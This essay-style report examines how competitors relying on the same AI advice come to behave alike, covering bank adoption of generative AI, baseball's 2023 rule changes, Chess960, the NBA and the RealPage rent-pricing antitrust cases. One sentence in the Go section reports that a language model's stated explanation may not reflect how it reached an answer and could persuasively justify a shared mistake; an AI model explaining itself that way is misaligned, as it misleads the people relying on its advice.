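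In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) uses real data on 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. He finds that a bank tends to be more profitable when banks of similar size are using generative AI, especially among large banks, and concludes that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". He warns that a fault in a widely used model could therefore hit many banks at once.

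Kikuchi's data don't establish that shared advice makes banks more likely to fail together. He counts a bank as an adopter if its official filings mention certain AI terms, and he links banks by size, not by which supplier they use. Banks' profits would also rise together if the banks learned from each other, which is part of his own explanation. Profits that rise together for that reason are weak evidence that banks would fail together.

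*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) constructs scenarios, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market follow the herd and make prices unstable. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to watch for, but not for judging how likely any of them is.

The Mills Review, a 2026 report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, warns that the regulator may be unable to find anyone responsible for decisions that AI makes. That is a separate problem from herding, but it could make herding harder to detect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the review, points out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how clients will use it, while the clients may not know the weaknesses. A bank may therefore not realise that its rivals have the same faulty component, just as the funds of 2007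 didn't know how many others held their shares.

None of these works documents a loss that many firms suffered together because they shared an AI model. Less direct observations show that different companies' models often make the same mistakes, and suggest that AI advice makes small investors' trades more alike. In August 2007, similar positions and heavy borrowing contributed to losses at many funds at once, but no AI assistant was involved.

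### When shared advice makes a field safer

Better advice also prevents ordinary errors, which are much more common than crises. Suppose the ten firms' shared advisor fails in 1% of years, while each firm on its own would fail in 5%. The expected number of failures per year falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of more than two failures in a year is 1%, slightly below the 1.2% for ten independent firms, so a field that can absorb only two failures is slightly less likely to break with the shared advisor. A field that can absorb four is less likely to break only if the advisor fails in less than about 0.006% of years.

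Similar strategies can also steady a market. Khandani and Lo point out that a fund that buys yesterday's losers is buying what others are anxious to sell, which slows the fall in price. They suggest that the growth of such trading may help explain why American share prices became less volatile in the decade before 2007. But the steadying effect depends on the funds continuing to trade, and in August 2007 many of them cut back at the same time.

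Go professionals have clearly gained from their shared programs, whose blind spot seems not to have hurt them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the AI researcher Marc Lanctot welcomes this improvement and hopes people will learn more from such systems. The paper adds that models can now explain their choices in English, which might help people notice bad advice. But Reed and colleagues note that a language model's explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so a model could give a persuasive explanation for a shared mistake.

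Whether shared advice makes a particular field safer depends on how much more accurate it is than what competitors would otherwise use, and how often they fail together in unusual conditions. Ordinary results don't measure the second factor. The funds' own records gave them little warning of August 2007, and KataGo had beaten strong opponents for years before Wang and colleagues found its weakness by searching for it. The equivalent search in finance would be to give many firms' systems the same rare and difficult case, such as a sudden fall in the value of the shares they all hold, and count how many try to sell.

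The answer also depends on whether outsiders would buy when the group sells. Khandani and Lo suggest that prices may have recovered on 10 August 2007 partly because new investors saw that the shares had become too cheap. If those investors had used the same models and faced the same limits as the funds, they would probably have been selling too.

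## How have leagues and regulators responded?

A baseball club can win extra games by getting its batters hit by more pitches, but this makes the league's games worse to watch. According to Sweet, Judd Cramer teaches this to his Harvard students as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who wants something different. The league sells the entertainment but depends on the clubs to produce it, and the clubs mostly want to win.

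Suppose a club that adopts a dull tactic earns $5 million a year from extra wins, at its rivals' expense, but drives away some fans, which costs each of the league's 30 clubs $0.5 million. A club that adopts it alone gains $4.5 million. If all 30 adopt it, the extra wins cancel out and each club loses 30 × $0.5 million, or $15 million. A club that then drops it alone loses $5 million from wins and recovers only $0.5 million from fans. No club has a reason to stop on its own, although all would be richer if they stopped together, so the league has to act.

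### Baseball changes what pays

*How MLB's New Rules Changed the Game in 2023* (Paine, 2023) describes several rules that Major League Baseball's competition committee voted for together in September 2022. One limited the infield shift, a tactic clubs had developed from records of where each batter hits the ball. Against a left-handed power hitter, a club would often put three infielders between first and second base, one of them well out on the grass. Clubs now have to keep four players on the infield, two on each side of second base. In 2023, its first season, a new clock gave pitchers 15 seconds to throw, or 20 with runners on base. The league also made the bases larger and limited how often a pitcher can step off or throw to a base to hold a runner close.

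The 2022 and 2023 figures come from the league's *Attendance up, game time down in record-setting '23 season* (2023), except the batting averages, which come from Newsday (2023). The 2025 figures come from the league's *MLB attendance reaches 71.4 million* (2025). The 2026 figures come from StatMuse and cover about the first 45% of the season.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game length | 3 h 4 min | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 38 min (2025) |
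| Batting average | .243 | .248 | .243 (2026) |
| Runs per game, both teams | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 (2026) |
| Attempted steals per game | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 (2026) |
| Successful steals | 75% | 80% | 76% (2026) |
| Total attendance | 64.6 million | 70.7 million | 71.4 million (2025) |

The pitch clock has had the clearest effect, and clubs can't do much to get around it. Games averaged between 2 hours 56 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes in every season from 2015 to 2022, then got 24 minutes shorter in 2023 and stayed that way. The number of games lasting three and a half hours or more fell from 390 in 2021 to nine in 2023.

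Clubs had more ways around the limit on the shift. Early in 2023, the limit seemed to be working as intended. The league's *MLB maintaining trend of quicker games, more steals and hits* (2023) reported that left-handed batters' average on balls in play had risen from .283 to .293, and their average on ground balls pulled to the right side had risen 35 points. But clubs soon put a third infielder almost directly behind second base, which is legal and recovers part of the old shift, according to MASN's *It sure looks like a home run* (2024). By the middle of 2026, the overall batting average was back to its level before the rule. Batting averages usually rise a little in summer, so the full-season figure may be slightly higher, but the American League, one of the two halves of Major League Baseball, hit only .244 for all of 2025 (StatMuse).

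*The Effects of Major League Baseball's Ban on Infield Shifts* (2024) explains why forecasts of such a ban's effects tend to be wrong. Analysts had compared at-bats with and without the shift and found that it modestly lowered left-handed batters' averages. That comparison assumes players don't otherwise change how they play. After a ban, pitchers can throw different pitches, and hitters who no longer face the shift can try to pull the ball harder. Infield positioning also doesn't matter when a batter strikes out, and teams still struck out about 8.3 times a game in 2026, compared with 8.8 in 2019.

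The rules on stealing changed the advice without forbidding anything. Suppose a successful steal adds 0.2 runs and being caught loses 0.45. A runner should then go only if his chance of success is above 69% (0.45 ÷ 0.65). At the 2022 success rate, the average attempt gained 0.04 runs, and at the 2023 rate 0.07. Clubs' analysts could use the same method and recommend more steals, including by runners who had been just too slow. The success rate has since fallen most of the way back to its 2022 level, probably because pitchers and catchers adjusted, but teams still attempt as many steals as in 2023. Changing the payoff of a choice looks like the most durable way to change how a field plays, because clubs' own analysts then recommend what the league wants.

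The rise in attendance is harder to credit to the rules. The 2023 total was 9.6% above 2022, but crowds in 2022 had not yet recovered from the pandemic, and about two thirds of the gain only brought them back to the 2019 level. Growth has since almost stopped. The Associated Press' *MLB attendance rises slightly for 3rd straight increase* reports that the 2025 total was up 0.1% and that the average per date fell by 0.3%, partly because two clubs were playing in minor-league parks. Still, attendance is no longer falling, as it was from 2017 to 2019. Players, fans and executives largely agree that the new rules made baseball more exciting, according to the Associated Press' *MLB's made a lot of rule changes over the past few years*.

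Baseball changed its rules to help hitters before teams employed analysts. After batting fell sharply in 1968, the league lowered the pitcher's mound (NBC Sports Boston, *How MLB rule changes are affecting game length, runs and more*, 2023).

### Chess makes stored advice worth less

Chess players can't use an engine during a game, so its opening advice helps them only if they remember it. A randomized starting position takes away most of that help. In Chess960, also called Fischer Random or Freestyle Chess, the pawns start as usual, but the organisers draw the arrangement of the pieces behind them at random. The bishops must stand on squares of different colours and the king must stand between the rooks, which allows 960 starting positions, including the usual one.

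An engine can recommend moves from any of the 960 starting positions in Freestyle chess. But a player who spent ten hours studying each position would need 9,600 hours, nearly five working years, and would use only one position per game. Chess.com's *Announcing The 2026 Freestyle Friday Championship* (2026) says the random start "strips away opening theory", but what players have learned from engines about judging positions should carry over.

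The International Chess Federation (FIDE) held world championships in Chess960, also called freestyle chess, in 2019 and 2022. In January 2026 it agreed to hold a joint world championship with Freestyle Chess, a private organiser with which it had been in dispute (ChessBase, *Freestyle Chess World Championship*, 2026). FIDE (2026) also announced that nobody may call an event an official world championship in any format without its written consent. Eight grandmasters played in the joint championship at Weissenhaus, Germany, in February for $300,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for the winner.

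FIDE reported that Magnus Carlsen won the qualifying stage with 4.5 points out of 7, half a point ahead of Vincent Keymer, Fabiano Caruana and Nodirbek Abdusattorov. *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship 2026*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists him as champion. One short event is weak evidence of skill, but the result mildly suggests that Carlsen did not owe his success in ordinary chess to better preparation. The next championship is due in February 2027, along with the first women's championship. Players can qualify through an online or over-the-board event, including a weekly series on Chess.com that runs until 18 December 2026. Keymer has already qualified by winning an open tournament in April.

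FIDE has not tried to replace ordinary chess, so players who like deep preparation can keep doing it. The new format is therefore a weaker intervention than baseball's, which applied to every club.

### Limits on spending and on help during play

When all thirty clubs buy the same kind of analysis, none gains an advantage over the others. Rob Manfred, the commissioner of baseball, called this "an arms race to nowhere", according to Metsmerized Online. The site also reports that the New York Mets had tripled their analytics group under new owners. A cap on such spending would save every club money without changing the average club's record.

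In June 2023, Major League Baseball officials discussed limiting clubs' off-field spending. RealGM's *MLB Considering Limitations On Off Field Spending* says the idea covered technology, player development and scouting. The strongest argument for a limit is that rich clubs can afford more of all three, which fits the finding that high-payroll clubs came to employ more analysts than low-payroll ones. A cap on staff would eliminate jobs, and the league publicly denied planning a cap. MLB Trade Rumors (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said the league was only gathering information on suppliers' prices, to save money and "to ensure equal access to all technology." The owners announced no change at that month's meeting.

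If the league negotiated one contract to give every club equal access, clubs that now choose their own systems would move towards a single supplier and could all repeat its mistakes.

The owners have since focused on players' pay. In May 2026 they proposed a payroll limit of $245.3 million for 2027, with a minimum of $171.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). The Los Angeles Dodgers had a payroll of $415.2 million that spring. Owners last proposed a firm cap in 1994, and the strike that followed cancelled the World Series. A cap on players' pay alone would probably increase competition for analysts, because a rich club that can't spend $170 million over the limit on players will look for other ways to buy wins.

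Rules against help during play are simpler. Chess and shogi ban engines at the board, and FIFA barred its World Cup assistant during live play. The National Football League is more permissive and lets coaches search past plays with Copilot on the sideline.

Rules against consulting an advisor during play don't stop competitors from preparing alike, but they limit a shared advisor's influence to what people can remember. In Go, that is mostly the opening. If two players could consult the same engine throughout, they might play most of the game alike. A ban also protects the skill that spectators come to see, but it is much easier to enforce in a tournament hall than online.

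### The NBA leaves its line alone

Ira Boudway of Bloomberg argues, in an article summarized by FlowingData, that the NBA has fallen into an "efficiency trap" like baseball's and should use baseball's 2023 rules as its model. The NBA has not moved its three-point line in response.

One reason for caution is that a change could reduce scoring. In the earlier example of the best mix of shots, the average three was worth 1.3 − 0.5x points, where x is the share of shots that are threes. If the league moved the line back far enough to cut that to 1.2 − 0.5x, and nothing else changed, the best share of threes would fall from 43.75% to 37.5%. The average shot would then be worth 1.013 points instead of 1.053, and each team would score about 3.6 fewer points a game. Kevin Rader, the Harvard statistician, thinks scoring is part of what fans enjoy.

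People also disagree about whether there is a problem. Sweet notes that today's game is faster, with more possessions, passing and movement. Teams differ a good deal in how many threes they take, and the league average stopped rising in 2025–26 without any new rule. Baseball had stronger grounds to act in 2022, when its batting average was the lowest since 1968 and games had lasted over three hours for years. But waiting has a drawback if players spend that time training for a game that the league later changes.

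### Rent software and competition law

Shared advice can also benefit competitors at their customers' expense. American landlords are the main test case. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. It collected confidential records of applications, signed leases, renewals and occupancy from landlords' computer systems, and its software used rivals' records to recommend each landlord's rents.

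The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two landlords who independently choose the same rent don't break it, and neither do two who happen to use the same software. The government therefore had to argue that the landlords had coordinated, not just that they shared an advisor. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Justice Department alleged that landlords made two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to pool confidential data and the other to use a product that they and RealPage knew was designed to align prices. Special rules in the software, called guardrails, could override the model and tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed strategy at meetings that RealPage hosted.

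RealPage settled the case against it in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). When the software recommends a rent, it can use the landlord's own records and public information but, with narrow exceptions, not a rival's confidential data. RealPage can train its models on confidential records only if they are at least twelve months old and don't come from current leases, and the models can't estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

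If a new building has too little history of its own, the software can borrow data from another building to estimate how renters will respond to prices. One clause of the settlement bars rival owners in the same metropolitan area from borrowing the same data, because their estimates, and therefore their rents, would tend to match.

RealPage's settlement bars its software from using a rival's current leases, which were its most sensitive information, but the company can still sell competing landlords the same product, built on a common model. The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* calls the case "much ado about nothing" and says landlords can carry on mostly as usual. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) says the deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy." Both suggest that the settlement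 changes little, which slightly understates the effect of the limit on lease data. However, the software can still use public prices, and the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software were reacting to public prices.

Beginning in late 2022, renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords and managers. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements therefore don't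 establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

Other cases continue. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to stop using software that relies on rivals' confidential data and to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. Several states say the federal deal doesn't end their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled a March 2027 trial date.

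Courts disagree on how to judge such software. Some treat a shared pricing algorithm as potentially illegal in itself, as they would an ordinary price-fixing agreement, while others weigh its benefits against its harms. A federal court let the stricter theory proceed in a case against another supplier, Yardi, while a California court ruled for Yardi in a separate case, citing evidence from the software's source code (Baker McKenzie, 2025). According to the law firm Davis Polk, whether an algorithm used competitors' information has been important in deciding these cases.

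State legislatures have tried to settle the question themselves. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and, for New York, on Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

| State | What the law forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates landlords | In force December 2025, partly blocked September 2026 |
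| California | In any industry, using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to follow its prices | In force January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Setting rents or occupancy with software that uses rivals' nonpublic data | In force January 2026 |
| New Jersey | Certain kinds of coordination on rents, including by algorithm | Takes effect July 2027 |

California's law defines a shared pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. That definition probably doesn't cover two shops that ask the same chatbot for a price and give it only their own figures, even if they get the same answer.

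New York's law went furthest, and it has been challenged under the First Amendment. On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the ban on following the software's recommendations. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that she treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, even though a program generates it, so the state has to show a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose. She called the decision a "close call". New York had argued that the law regulates conduct, and that a supplier connects landlords who never speak to each other, as a hub connects spokes, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). The state has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes.

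### Powers that most markets lack

Baseball's new rules took effect about five months after a committee vote and applied to every club. The rent lawsuits took about four years to reach the main settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. A league can move this fast because its members have agreed to follow its rules, and because it can see a rule's effects within a season and revise it.

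Competitors in other fields usually can't make such rules themselves. If thirty supermarket chains agreed to cap their spending on AI, they would risk prosecution under the antitrust law the government used against the landlords. Baseball has had a partial exemption from that law since a Supreme Court decision in 1922. A league can also ban players from consulting an engine without starting a free speech dispute, whereas a state that told landlords not to follow a program's advice ended up in court.

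Some markets do have a body with similar powers. A stock exchange writes the rules for trading on it and can halt trading, financial supervisors can limit how much banks borrow, and the owner of an online marketplace can decide which pricing tools its sellers may connect. But these bodies' interests may differ from a league's. A league loses money when fans get bored, so it has a reason to stop clubs from following advice that makes games dull. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may earn more when its sellers' prices rise, and an association of landlords would have no reason to object to software that raised all its members' rents. In those cases, the pressure has to come from customers or the government.

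Employers who buy hiring software from the same supplier have no league and face little pressure of this kind. American regulators can compare how often an employer's software recommends applicants of different races, but that test doesn't show whether these employers are all rejecting the same person.
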